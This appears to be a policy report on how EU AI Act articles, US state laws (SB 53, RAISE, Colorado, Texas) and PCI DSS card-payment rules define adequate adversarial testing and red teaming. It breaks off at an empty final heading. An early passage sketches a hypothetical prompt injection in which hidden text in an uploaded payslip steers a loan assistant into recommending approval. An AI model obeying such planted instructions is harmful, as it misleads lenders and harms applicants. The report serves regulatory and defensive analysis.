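# What counts as adequate adversarial testing of AI when the law sets no thresholds

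## What the laws demand and what they leave open

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make an AI model or system fail or cause harm, as an attacker would. Ordinary software tests check whether a product works when used as intended. An adversarial tester writes prompts meant to make a chatbot break its safety rules, or hides instructions in a document that the system will read. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have written this practice into AI law, in some places as a duty and in others as a defence for companies that find their own faults. Few specified how hard a company has to try or what result is good enough.

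Laws often use "adversarial testing" and "red teaming" interchangeably. In this report, red teaming means only adversarial testing by people, often with tools, who pursue a goal and adapt to what they find. Two older terms come from computer security. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system by exploiting its weaknesses. A vulnerability scan automatically checks a system against a list of known weaknesses, without exploiting them.

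The differences between these tests are easier to see with a hypothetical lender that makes consumer loans in Ireland and Colorado. It has built an AI assistant on a language model that it licenses from a large developer. The assistant answers applicants' questions, reads the payslips they upload and recommends to a loan officer whether to approve. A vulnerability scan of the lender's web server might find outdated software. A penetration tester would use that software to reach the loan database. Both could miss the assistant's own weakness, that it takes in text from strangers. To test that, someone has to upload a payslip with invisible text telling the assistant to recommend approval. If that fails and the tester keeps rewording the text until an unqualified applicant gets a recommendation, the exercise has become red teaming.

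How much of this the lender must do depends on what sort of requirement the law contains, and three sorts are easy to run together:

- A scope threshold is a number that decides who falls under a duty, such as the computing power that a developer used in training.
- A process threshold is a minimum for how a test is done, such as its length, the testers' skill or their access to the system.
- A result threshold is a pass mark, meaning the outcome that a system must reach.

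A statute can be full of numbers and still give a tester no guidance, if all of them concern scope.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit duty to conduct adversarial testing of one's own product. Article 55 requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general models, to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The stated purpose is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks specific to the most powerful models that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market. Article 51 sets a threshold for scope, presuming that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps)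 to train it.

That wording does set some specific requirements. The duty includes documenting the tests, so a provider who tests but keeps no record has breached it. The model is what must be tested, so the duty falls on the developer who supplies it to the lender, not on the lender. The tester also has to look for large harms. A prompt that gets the model to help with a biological weapon fits the definition of systemic risk well, but one that gets it to insult someone does not.

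The requirement that protocols be standardised and reflect the state of the art is harder to apply. A protocol becomes standardised once some body has agreed on it and published it, which is much slower than the pace at which methods of attacking language models change. A provider that runs a published set of attacks from two years ago can claim standardisation but hardly the state of the art, while one whose in-house team invents new attacks each month has the opposite problem. Article 55 has no rule for choosing between them. It also does not set the number of testers or attempts, the access that testers should have, or the finding that would make a release unlawful. The Act does not define adversarial testing, although an annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of it.

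EU laws open with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. *Recital 114* calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", which suggests that a provider who first tests after launch has tested too late. It also refers to "internal or independent external testing" and adds "as appropriate". The natural reading is that a provider may use its own staff, though some circumstances might require an outside tester. The recital does not identify those circumstances.

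The drafters expected other documents to fill these gaps. Until there is a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance), providers may rely on a code of practice. The EU has had a voluntary one since July 2025. Under Article 55, a provider who follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" for it to assess, but the article gives no criteria for what is adequate. The whole article has applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not change that date.

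Separate rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by use. Assessing whether a person is creditworthy is one of the listed uses, so the lender's assistant is high-risk. The lender counts as its provider because it built the system and put it into service under its own name. Article 15 requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to make their systems resilient to outsiders who try to change how the systems behave. It lists kinds of attack that the defences should address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not expressly require adversarial testing, but it implies some, since a provider could hardly show that a system resists attack without attacking it.

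Article 9(8) comes closest to addressing what is good enough. Providers must test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of attacks that succeed, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit on that quantity. Requiring providers to define both in advance is useful because it stops them from looking at the results first and then declaring them satisfactory.

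Article 9(8) is best described as a duty to set a result threshold, because the provider picks the number. Before testing, the lender could write down that at most one in a thousand hidden-instruction attacks may win a recommendation to approve, or it could write down one in five. Both are probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The Act's only basis for choosing between them is the word "appropriate", since it gives no figure for lending or any other use. An inspector could establish in an afternoon that the lender had set a threshold. To judge whether one in a thousand was strict enough, the inspector would have to look outside the text and argue from the effects on loans, fraud losses and applicants' privacy.

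Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 applies yet. Both were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review confirms that the 2027 date applies to credit assessment. One reason the legislators gave for the delay was that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, which suggests that the articles are hard to follow without them.

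Under the amended timetable, the high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If the lender launches in 2026 and makes no significant change to the design, it may never have to meet Article 9(8) for this assistant. But companies often replace the model underneath such a product, so the exemption may not last long.

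The Omnibus also added a rule that does depend on results and applies much earlier, from 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and, according to recital 12, general image generators where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

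Those words are more useful to a tester than anything in Article 55. "Demonstrably" implies evidence, and "reproducible" suggests that a single output nobody can repeat would not put a system under the ban. Under the recital, providers must also allow for people who get round the safeguards "without significant technical modification", which suggests someone who writes clever prompts rather than someone who retrains the model. Recital 13 adds that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not stop legitimate red teaming to check compliance, where national law allows it. But "sufficiently reduce" has no number attached, so a provider whose filter stops 99 attempts in 100 cannot tell from the text whether that is sufficient.

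### The American laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but for a little over a year it had a federal definition of red teaming. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, and counted discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. The order also directed developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government, but set no standard for those results. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records that the order was revoked in January 2025 and that its successor, Executive Order 14179, shifted federal policy towards US leadership and removing barriers to AI development. The 2023 definition no longer obliges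 any company to test its systems, and the rules that bind companies today are mostly state laws.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its scope thresholds are precise. A "frontier" model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The law covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or a model's escape from control.

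SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These duties are codified in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains neither the term "adversarial testing" nor "red teaming". The law therefore governs the disclosure of tests, on the assumption that developers will run some.

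The law also requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false statements about doing so. If a developer's framework promises 500 hours of expert red teaming before each release, 500 hours becomes a legal minimum for that developer, whereas a promise of "appropriate testing" commits a developer to very little. Each company can therefore write its own process and result thresholds, and a cautious lawyer might advise keeping them vague. Publication encourages more specific commitments, because customers, journalists and officials can compare the frameworks and embarrass the company with the least detailed one, but it is unclear how strong that pressure is. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when developers themselves report growing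 biological and cyber risks.

California had considered a stricter approach. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safeguards subject to third-party auditing and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have prohibited releasing models that pose "an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harms". That standard applied to results but set no numerical limit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the analysis describes his emphasis on the "evidence dilemma", the difficulty of regulating a risk before good evidence about it exists. This is a reasonable objection to any fixed pass mark, because a legislature that guesses the number wrong can entrench a weak test or forbid a harmless product. The objection is weaker for process thresholds, because a legislature can require a minimum amount of time for testers without knowing the true probability of a catastrophe.

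New York went through a similar sequence with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying models that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as eWeek reported in *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and legislators agreed on amendments that follow California's law instead of defining unreasonable risk, and she signed the amendments in March 2026.

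The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's figures for computing power, revenue and catastrophic harm, and drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, which is somewhat more than California's text requires, and publish the same summaries. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including on additional reporting. That office could in time press developers for more detail about their tests, but the statute does not require it to.

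Both laws set specific deadlines for reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They have 30 days to publish a materially changed framework, and must normally send officials a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. Neither law sets comparable figures for the tests that these documents describe.

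Neither law covers the lender, because it has trained no frontier model. Colorado's law does cover it, but that law has changed completely. The 2024 version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and presumed that developers who met its requirements had taken such care. The insurance publisher IRMI explains that a company could also defend itself by showing that it had discovered and cured a violation through "adversarial testing or red teaming". Many older summaries of Colorado law include this defence, but it never became available because the state repealed and replaced the act weeks before its start date. Morrison Foerster (2026) state that the 2024 act "will not take effect".

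The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI might delay it. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as lending. The lender will have to tell applicants that it uses such a tool, explain the tool's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, keep records for three years and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The law does not require any testing and gives the lender no credit for it. The law would not have covered the assistant if it had only answered questions, under a policy forbidding its use in credit decisions.

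Companies that sell such tools in Colorado must give their customers a list of "known limitations", including known risks. This could help a buyer who wants to know how a product fails under attack, but a seller who has never attacked its own product has few failures to disclose. Compliance with the new act is no defence to a discrimination or consumer-protection claim, however, so a court could still ask whether the lender had taken proper care.

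Texas offers the reward for testing that Colorado abandoned. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who does business or deploys an AI system in the state, and it prohibits certain harmful uses of AI. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a defendant escapes liability if it discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Substantial compliance with a recognised risk-management framework, such as the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is another defence. The safe harbour gives companies a reason to look for faults but sets no minimum effort. On the wording that DLA Piper quotes, ten minutes of prompting that happened to expose a violation would seem to qualify as well as a month's work by specialists. A company that tested hard but missed the violation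 would need one of the other defences.

### The three thresholds compared

The laws on the most capable models all use numerical thresholds to define what they cover. The others define their coverage by type of use or place of business. Where the laws impose process requirements, they describe them with adjectives or set rules about timing and records. No law in the table sets a numerical pass mark for adversarial testing. The EU's new ban and Article 9(8) come nearest, but the ban states its standard in words and Article 9(8) leaves the figure to the provider. China is the main exception among large jurisdictions, because its rules do contain numerical pass marks.

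| Law | Applies from | What it does about testing | Scope threshold | Process threshold | Result threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Requires adversarial testing and a record of it | 10^25 operations (presumption) | No figure; "state of the art" protocols | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9(8) and 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Requires testing before market and resilience to attack | No number; defined mainly by use | No figure; metrics fixed before the test | Provider must set its own |
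| EU AI Act, ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Presupposes testing of safeguards | None | None | In words only: "reliably prevent" |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Requires disclosure of assessments; developer must follow its own framework | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the main duties | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
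| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | As in California, with more detail | As in California | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | No testing duty; sellers disclose known limitations | No number; defined by use | None | None |
| Texas, HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | Rewards finding violations by testing, or following a framework | None | None | None |

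## How penetration testing for card payments was made specific

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to conduct adversarial testing but doesn't specify how much effort is enough or set a pass mark. Companies that handle payment cards were in a similar position in December 2004, when a new industry standard required them to run a penetration test every year without explaining what one was. The card industry made a documented test method compulsory only in mid-2015. It never set a pass mark for the penetration test, though it set one for the vulnerability scans that companies must also run.

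### Who wrote the standard and who enforces it

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private rulebook for protecting card data. Version 1.0 was Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004). In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which has maintained the standard since. The standard has twelve groups of requirements, from firewalls to staff policies, and the eleventh covers testing. It applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, including shops, banks and the firms that host their systems. If the hypothetical lender takes loan repayments by debit card, it has to comply.

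The standard is enforced mainly through contracts. The card brands bind the banks in their networks, and the bank that handles a merchant's card payments binds the merchant. Version 1.0 already required merchants to pass the duty on to any third party with access to card data, and to secure the card industry's right to investigate after a break-in. Each brand runs its own compliance programme. Large merchants generally hire a Qualified Security Assessor, a firm the Council has approved to check compliance, while smaller ones fill in a questionnaire. A merchant that refuses to comply risks penalties and eventually losing the ability to take cards.

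### From one sentence to a documented method

Requirement 11.3 of version 1.0 was a single sentence. Companies had to run penetration tests on their networks and applications every year, and again whenever they made a significant upgrade or change. The sentence gave three examples of such changes, including a new web server. It did not define a penetration test, specify who could run one or require the company to fix what the tester found.

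The neighbouring requirement, 11.2, called for quarterly vulnerability scans and required the external ones to be done by vendors that the card industry had qualified. Companies therefore had two testing duties. The scans were cheaper and much more clearly defined than the penetration tests, and some readers concluded that scans were nearly enough. In August 2007 a contributor to a security mailing list complained that the standard was vague and suggested that a company might never need a penetration test. Wright (2007), in *FW*, replied by quoting 11.3 and insisting that the standard was not vague at all. He was right that the duty existed, but the sentence he quoted did not settle what counted as fulfilling it.

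The first official guidance was a four-page supplement, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008). It distinguished penetration tests from scans, which exploit nothing. The tester could be an employee or an outsider, but had to be experienced and organisationally separate from the people who ran the target. A firewall's administrator, for example, should not test it. If the tester got in, the company should correct the flaw and repeat the test "until the test is clean".

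All of this was advice, because a supplement cannot change the standard. The Council had no reporting requirements for penetration tests, and it declined to define a "significant" change, saying that this depended too much on each company's network. It also told testers to leave out attacks that only knock a system offline, since these do not expose card data, which is all the standard protects. A retailer might well care more about losing a day of sales than about a few stolen card numbers.

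The supplement left plenty of room for dispute. Network Intelligence's *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Guidance* later described scope as one of the most confusing aspects of the duty. A practitioner writing in Tenable's *Committing to the 12-Step Program of PCI DSS* called the requirement "quite vague" before version 3. Both companies sell security services and had reasons to welcome stricter rules, but the PCI Security Standards Council was hearing similar complaints. Its *PCI DSS and PA-DSS* (2013), a preview of version 3.0, attributed the rewriting of the duty to requests for more detail about penetration tests and more stringent checks of scope. It also named inconsistent assessments as a general problem. The Council responded by giving companies more flexibility in how they protected data, while giving assessors "more rigorous and specific testing procedures" for checking the result.

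Version 3.0 itself, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2013), appeared that November. Companies now had to implement a test methodology that:

- follows an industry-accepted approach, such as the guide SP 800-115 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- covers the whole perimeter of the cardholder data environment (the people, processes and systems that handle card data) and all critical systems;
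- includes attacks from both inside and outside the network;
- tests any barriers that the company relies on to keep systems out of scope;
- looks in applications for, at a minimum, a list of common coding flaws given elsewhere in the standard;
- includes operating systems and the components that run the network;
- takes account of threats and vulnerabilities experienced in the past 12 months;
- specifies how long to keep the results and the records of repairs.

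The fourth item concerned segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a break-in to one part does not open the rest. Systems that are properly cut off from card data fall outside the standard. This saves companies a great deal of money, so they had a strong incentive to declare that their barriers worked. Version 3.0 required them to test the barriers by attacking them at least once a year and after any change to them. It also turned the 2008 advice about repairs into requirement 11.3.3, under which companies must correct exploitable vulnerabilities and test again to verify the corrections.

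The Council gave companies until 30 June 2015 to adopt the new methodology. Even then, the standard did not set a number of days, testers or attempts. Under its guidance column, the "type, depth, and complexity" of testing depended on the company's environment and risk assessment. The meaning of "industry-accepted" also depended partly on outside documents, much as "state of the art" does in Article 55. But the card standard named an example, so an assessor had at least one published method to compare with the company's.

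### Scans sold as penetration tests

Three months before that deadline, the PCI Security Standards Council replaced the 2008 supplement with its much longer *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015). In the announcement, *PCI Council Publishes Guidance on Penetration Testing* (2015), the Council noted that testing was the only part of the standard where compliance had fallen over the past year, and that poor segmentation often let intruders compromise networks that companies had considered out of scope.

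The guidance said the difference between a scan and a penetration test "still causes confusion within the industry", seven years after the Council had first explained it. A scan takes seconds or minutes per machine and a penetration test can take days or weeks, so a supplier who relabelled a scanner's output as a penetration test could charge less than one who did the work. A buyer who needed only a document to show the assessor had little reason to object. The guidance gave assessors grounds to refuse such a document by stating that "simply running an automated tool does not satisfy the penetration testing requirement". A bare list of vulnerabilities was not an adequate report either. The tester had to interpret what the tools found, try to exploit it and explain what an attacker could gain. Computer Weekly's *PCI DSS version 3.0* had already advised merchants to state in their requests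 for bids that suppliers must follow a methodology.

The guidance listed certifications that might indicate a tester's skill, but did not endorse any and said that certificates alone were not enough. It suggested questions for the buyer to ask, such as how many years of experience the tester had, whether they had tested organisations of similar size, and which of the technologies in use they had worked with, but it set no minimum for any of these. Its recommendations on access were firmer. Testers should normally have full or partial knowledge of the target, because a tester who starts with none spends time and money finding out what the client could have told them. The client should also stop its active defences from interfering, so that the test shows whether the underlying service is secure if those defences fail.

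Before testing, the tester and client should agree on "success criteria", which define when the test is complete. Examples include reading restricted data without the expected access controls, or taking over a device that privileged users rely on. In the guidance's illustrative case, a clothing retailer with three online brands and its tester agreed to stop if the tester extracted data from a database or gained command access to any web server. While checking the scope, the tester found a backup site that was not on the client's list, and the client confirmed that it belonged in the test. The client then fixed every high- and medium-severity flaw within 90 days. It could get a clean report without fixing two lower-ranked problems: vulnerability to an attack that takes the site offline, and missing intrusion prevention at the backup site. The guidance called both "serious issues for a retailer"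 but not relevant to the card standard.

The stopping rule in that example is convenient for the client, but when a tester stops at the first database, the report can establish only that one route exists, not how many others there are.

The guidance ended its advice on reporting with a checklist for anyone who receives a test report. The checklist covers the tester's credentials and independence, the constraints on the test, how the tester determined the scope, and whether the tester tried to exploit what they found. The Council warned readers not to turn the answers into a score. The guidance was not binding, but it soon influenced internal rules. The University of South Carolina's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Penetration Testing Standard* (2015) took effect seven weeks after the guidance came out, and its definition of application testing follows the Council's almost word for word.

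### Smaller changes since 2015

Version 3.2 increased how often service providers must test their segmentation. They have had to do so every six months since 1 February 2018, instead of once a year, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS Requirement 11.3.4.1 impact timing of penetration tests*. The likely reason is that a hosting company's mistake can expose many merchants at once.

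Version 4.0 moved the penetration testing requirement from 11.3 to 11.4. Vendors disagree about how much else changed. BreachLock describes the level of specificity as new, while GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing* says the requirement is largely the same, with its intent better explained. The wording supports GuidePoint's reading, since the copy of 11.4.1 published by Securitm repeats most of the 2013 list and adds a documented approach to assessing and addressing the risk from exploitable vulnerabilities. Version 4.0.1, the minor revision of June 2024, still requires a yearly internal test by someone qualified and independent, according to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*.

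A bigger innovation was the "customised approach", which lets a company meet a requirement's objective by its own means if it analyses the risk. According to AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*, the objective for penetration testing is that periodic tests find exploitable weaknesses, the company corrects them, and any segmentation works. So even this outcome-based option sets no figure for how secure a system must be. Kroll's *The Impact of PCI DSS 4.0 on Organizational Penetration Testing Strategies* points out that "significant change" also remains open to argument. The Council had first declined to define it sixteen years earlier.

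### A pass mark for scans and none for penetration tests

The standard sets a numerical threshold for results only for external vulnerability scans. The threshold uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Under version 3.0, a company fails the scan if it has any vulnerability rated 4.0 or higher, or one of a set of automatic failures. It must then fix the problem and scan again until it passes.

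| | External scan | Internal scan | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Quarterly and after significant change | Quarterly and after significant change | Yearly and after significant change |
| Who does it | A vendor approved by the Council | Qualified staff or an outside firm, reasonably independent of the target | Qualified staff or an outside firm, organisationally independent; no approval needed |
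| What counts as passing | No flaw rated 4.0 or higher and no automatic failure | No unresolved flaw that the company's own ranking calls high-risk | No score; exploitable flaws corrected and retested |

External scans can have a numeric pass mark because most known flaws already have a published severity score, so two competent vendors should get similar results from the same server. The result of a penetration test depends on the tester's skill. If the rule were that the tester must fail to break in, the easiest way to pass would be to hire an unskilled one.

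Requiring repairs removes some of the incentive to choose a weak tester, because a successful break-in means more work rather than failure. But a weak tester still finds fewer flaws, so the company gets a smaller repair bill and an earlier clean report. The rules on method, competence and independence are meant to make weak testing harder, and in practice they serve the purpose that a pass mark serves for scans. An assessor who cannot say how secure a system is can still check that a suitable person attacked the right targets by a recognised method and that the company fixed the flaws they found.

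The scan threshold has a weakness because it treats each flaw separately. The 2015 guidance describes a tester who obtained login credentials by manipulating an error message, a flaw the scan had not flagged because its score was too low. Testers also chain flaws together, using one compromised server to attack the next, and several minor flaws can add up to a serious break-in. A company could therefore pass every scan and still lose its card data, which is why the standard requires both scans and penetration tests.

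### Whether card data became safer

Most of the public evidence comes from Verizon, which sells PCI assessments and investigates breaches, and it is better evidence about compliance than about security. Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* gave results for 2014, the year after version 3.0 appeared. The share of companies that met requirement 11 in full fell from 40% to 33%, while compliance with each of the other eleven requirements rose. Fortune (2015) quoted a Verizon director who called this a "definite surprise" given the number of breaches that year. Requirement 11 also covers scans, wireless checks and intrusion detection, so a company could fail it even if it had done its penetration tests.

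Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* gives more detail. Requirement 11 ranked last of the twelve for full compliance in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, 47.6% of organisations met it in full, and 67.7% met the part on penetration testing. In 15.4% of cases, companies failed the check that they had fixed exploitable flaws and retested them. These figures come from interim assessments, before companies correct problems for the final one, so they show whether controls stayed in place through the year.

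Only 61.5% of companies met the requirements for vulnerability scans, which have the clearest pass mark and, for external scans, a list of approved suppliers. Comparing this with penetration testing is a little unfair, since companies need four quarterly scans but only one yearly test. Still, it suggests that a precise rule does not guarantee compliance.

The sample is small. Verizon pooled data from six assessment firms and does not claim that the results represent all companies. The published percentages are consistent with about 34 organisations for 2022 and about 63 for 2023, so the apparent fall in full compliance with requirement 11, from 52.9% to 47.6%, could easily be chance. The requirement's long run of last-place rankings is more persuasive than any one year's figure.

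An annual check also encourages companies to concentrate their compliance work around the assessment. In Network Computing's *Most Organizations Fall Short On PCI DSS, Verizon Reports*, an interviewee compared compliance to a roller coaster that climbs when the assessor arrives and slides for the rest of the year. Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* warned that fear of penalties can lead to "teaching to the test".

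Verizon's investigators found in 2010 that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be PCI compliant, according to Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010). Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reported that none of the nearly 300 card breaches the firm investigated between 2010 and 2016 had hit an organisation that was fully compliant at the time.

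That cannot be luck, because about 66 of the 300 victims should have been compliant if compliance made no difference, even at the 22% rate that Verizon found when it first examined organisations for the 2010 report. By 2016 the rate was around 55%, based on the decline that Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* reports. One explanation is that the standard works. Another is that investigators who arrive after a breach search harder than assessors do and already know how the intruder got in. With hundreds of controls to check, they will nearly always find one that had lapsed. Both explanations are probably partly true, but Verizon's figures do not show how much each contributes. The figures also cover the standard as a whole, so they do not show what penetration testing contributed.

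### The assessors' record

The Council claims more than Verizon's data support. Vijayan (2015) reported the Council's position that a fully compliant company cannot be breached, so any company that is breached cannot have been compliant. Vijayan thought this might sound circular but saw some support for it in Verizon's early results. The problem with this argument is that no breach could count against the standard. It also leaves customers and banks unsure what an assessor's approval is worth. IAPP's *The Impact of New Payment Card Industry Standards on Business* acknowledges that compliant companies have been breached.

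Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, disclosed in January 2009 that intruders had been inside its network. The theft eventually came to about 130 million cards. The security firm Trustwave had assessed Heartland as compliant the year before. After the breach, Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said the assessors' audits had been of no value. In 2018 two of Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave for about $30 million, alleging it had missed the weaknesses the intruders used. Trustwave denied liability.

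The retailer Target lost the details of about 40 million cards in late 2013, weeks after an assessment had found it compliant. The intruders started with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and worked their way to the payment systems, the kind of path a segmentation test should find. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave in 2014, claiming that Trustwave had failed to spot the vulnerabilities. Trustwave replied that Target had not outsourced security to it and that it did not monitor Target's network. The banks withdrew their claims within days, so no court decided whether the assessment had been good enough.

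Trustwave's reply is fair but incomplete. An assessor sees a company for a limited time, relies partly on what the company shows it, and cannot prevent someone from changing a firewall rule the following week. But the company chooses and pays its assessor, which gives lenient firms a commercial advantage. The independence rule for testers is also fairly narrow. Under the 2015 guidance, the firm that assesses a company may also run its penetration test, provided the firm did not install, maintain or support the systems being tested.

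### What carries over to AI

Much of the 2013 and 2015 material would work for AI with little change. The lender could require in its contract that testers follow a written method, be independent of the team that built the assistant, consider attacks seen in the past year, and try to exploit what they find. It could also let the testers question its list of targets, as the tester in the clothing example did, because the lender might list only the chat window and forget that the assistant also reads emailed payslips. A supplier can run a fixed list of prompts and call it red teaming, much as one can run a scan and call it a penetration test.

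The card rules also suggest how to divide testing between a supplier and its customer. Under the 2015 guidance, a merchant that bought a payment application validated under the Council's separate software standard did not have to retest the application's functions, but did have to test its own installation. By analogy, the lender could rely on the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities and concentrate on its own instructions, uploads and permissions. This division works less well for a language model, because the model's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions and documents that the customer adds. A model that ignored instructions in hidden text during the developer's tests might follow them in the lender's product.

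Card security had the advantage of protecting one well-defined asset. The standard calls the card number "the defining factor for cardholder data", and this determines which systems are in scope, which attacks matter and when a tester may stop. The lender's assistant can fail by approving an unqualified applicant, revealing someone else's payslip or treating two similar people differently. Testers can define the first two as targets almost as precisely as the theft of a card number. The third may not show up in any single conversation, because detecting it requires comparing many applicants.

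The larger difficulty is confirming that a repair worked. When a company installs a missing software update, the tester can run the same attack again and get a fairly definite answer. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and a fix that blocks one wording may leave a slightly different one working. "Until the test is clean" therefore has no clear meaning unless someone decides how many attempts to make and how many successful attacks to tolerate. The card industry could do without a pass mark for penetration tests because most repairs lasted, but AI testers will find it harder to avoid setting one.

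Segmentation may be the most useful idea to borrow, because it does not depend on making the model reliable. If the assistant can recommend loans but not issue them, and can open only the current applicant's file, a successful attack does less damage. A tester can check those limits with ordinary penetration testing methods. The lender would need to repeat that check whenever the assistant gained a new permission, and repeat the attacks on the model whenever the developer updated it. Because the developer might update the model without the lender changing anything, "significant change" is even harder to define here than it is for card systems.

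Enforcement will be harder to copy. Five card brands controlled access to card payments, which almost every retailer needed, and they could tighten the terms without waiting for a legislature. Large AI developers could likewise put testing duties into their licences, and a customer such as a lender would probably have to accept them. But those contracts would bind only the developers' customers, and no private body has comparable power over the developers.

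## Supervised tests and fixed pass marks in other regimes

The card brands could not watch every merchant's penetration test, so they wrote down a method and relied on assessors to check that companies followed it. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU take part in tests, which is feasible because they require them only of the institutions whose failure would do the most damage. New York and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cover many more companies and mainly set how often they must test. China has gone furthest towards defining "good enough" by setting numerical pass marks for the output of AI models.

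### Who has to take a supervised test

The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014. Testers imitate attackers who might plausibly target a particular institution, such as a criminal group or a dishonest employee, and try to compromise a service that customers or markets depend on. Regulators call this threat-led penetration testing, but it is effectively red teaming. An ordinary penetration test often examines one system for technical flaws, whereas these tests also cover the staff, the procedures and the institution's ability to notice an intruder.

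The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 for national authorities to adopt if they chose. The EU then made such tests compulsory for important financial institutions through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 26 of DORA requires a test at least every three years, though the authority can shorten or lengthen the interval for a particular institution. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and follows the method and structure of TIBER-EU.

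The regulation has precise scope thresholds. It covers, for example, systemically important banks and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse an institution that meets the criteria, or add one that does not, after assessing its risks and its importance to the financial system. A consumer lender of ordinary size would be well outside the scope. CBEST has no equivalent list of criteria and no fixed interval between tests. Under the Bank of England's 2024 guide to the scheme, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators choose institutions as part of their supervisory cycle. They can also request a test after an incident or agree to one that an institution proposes.

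### A test from start to finish

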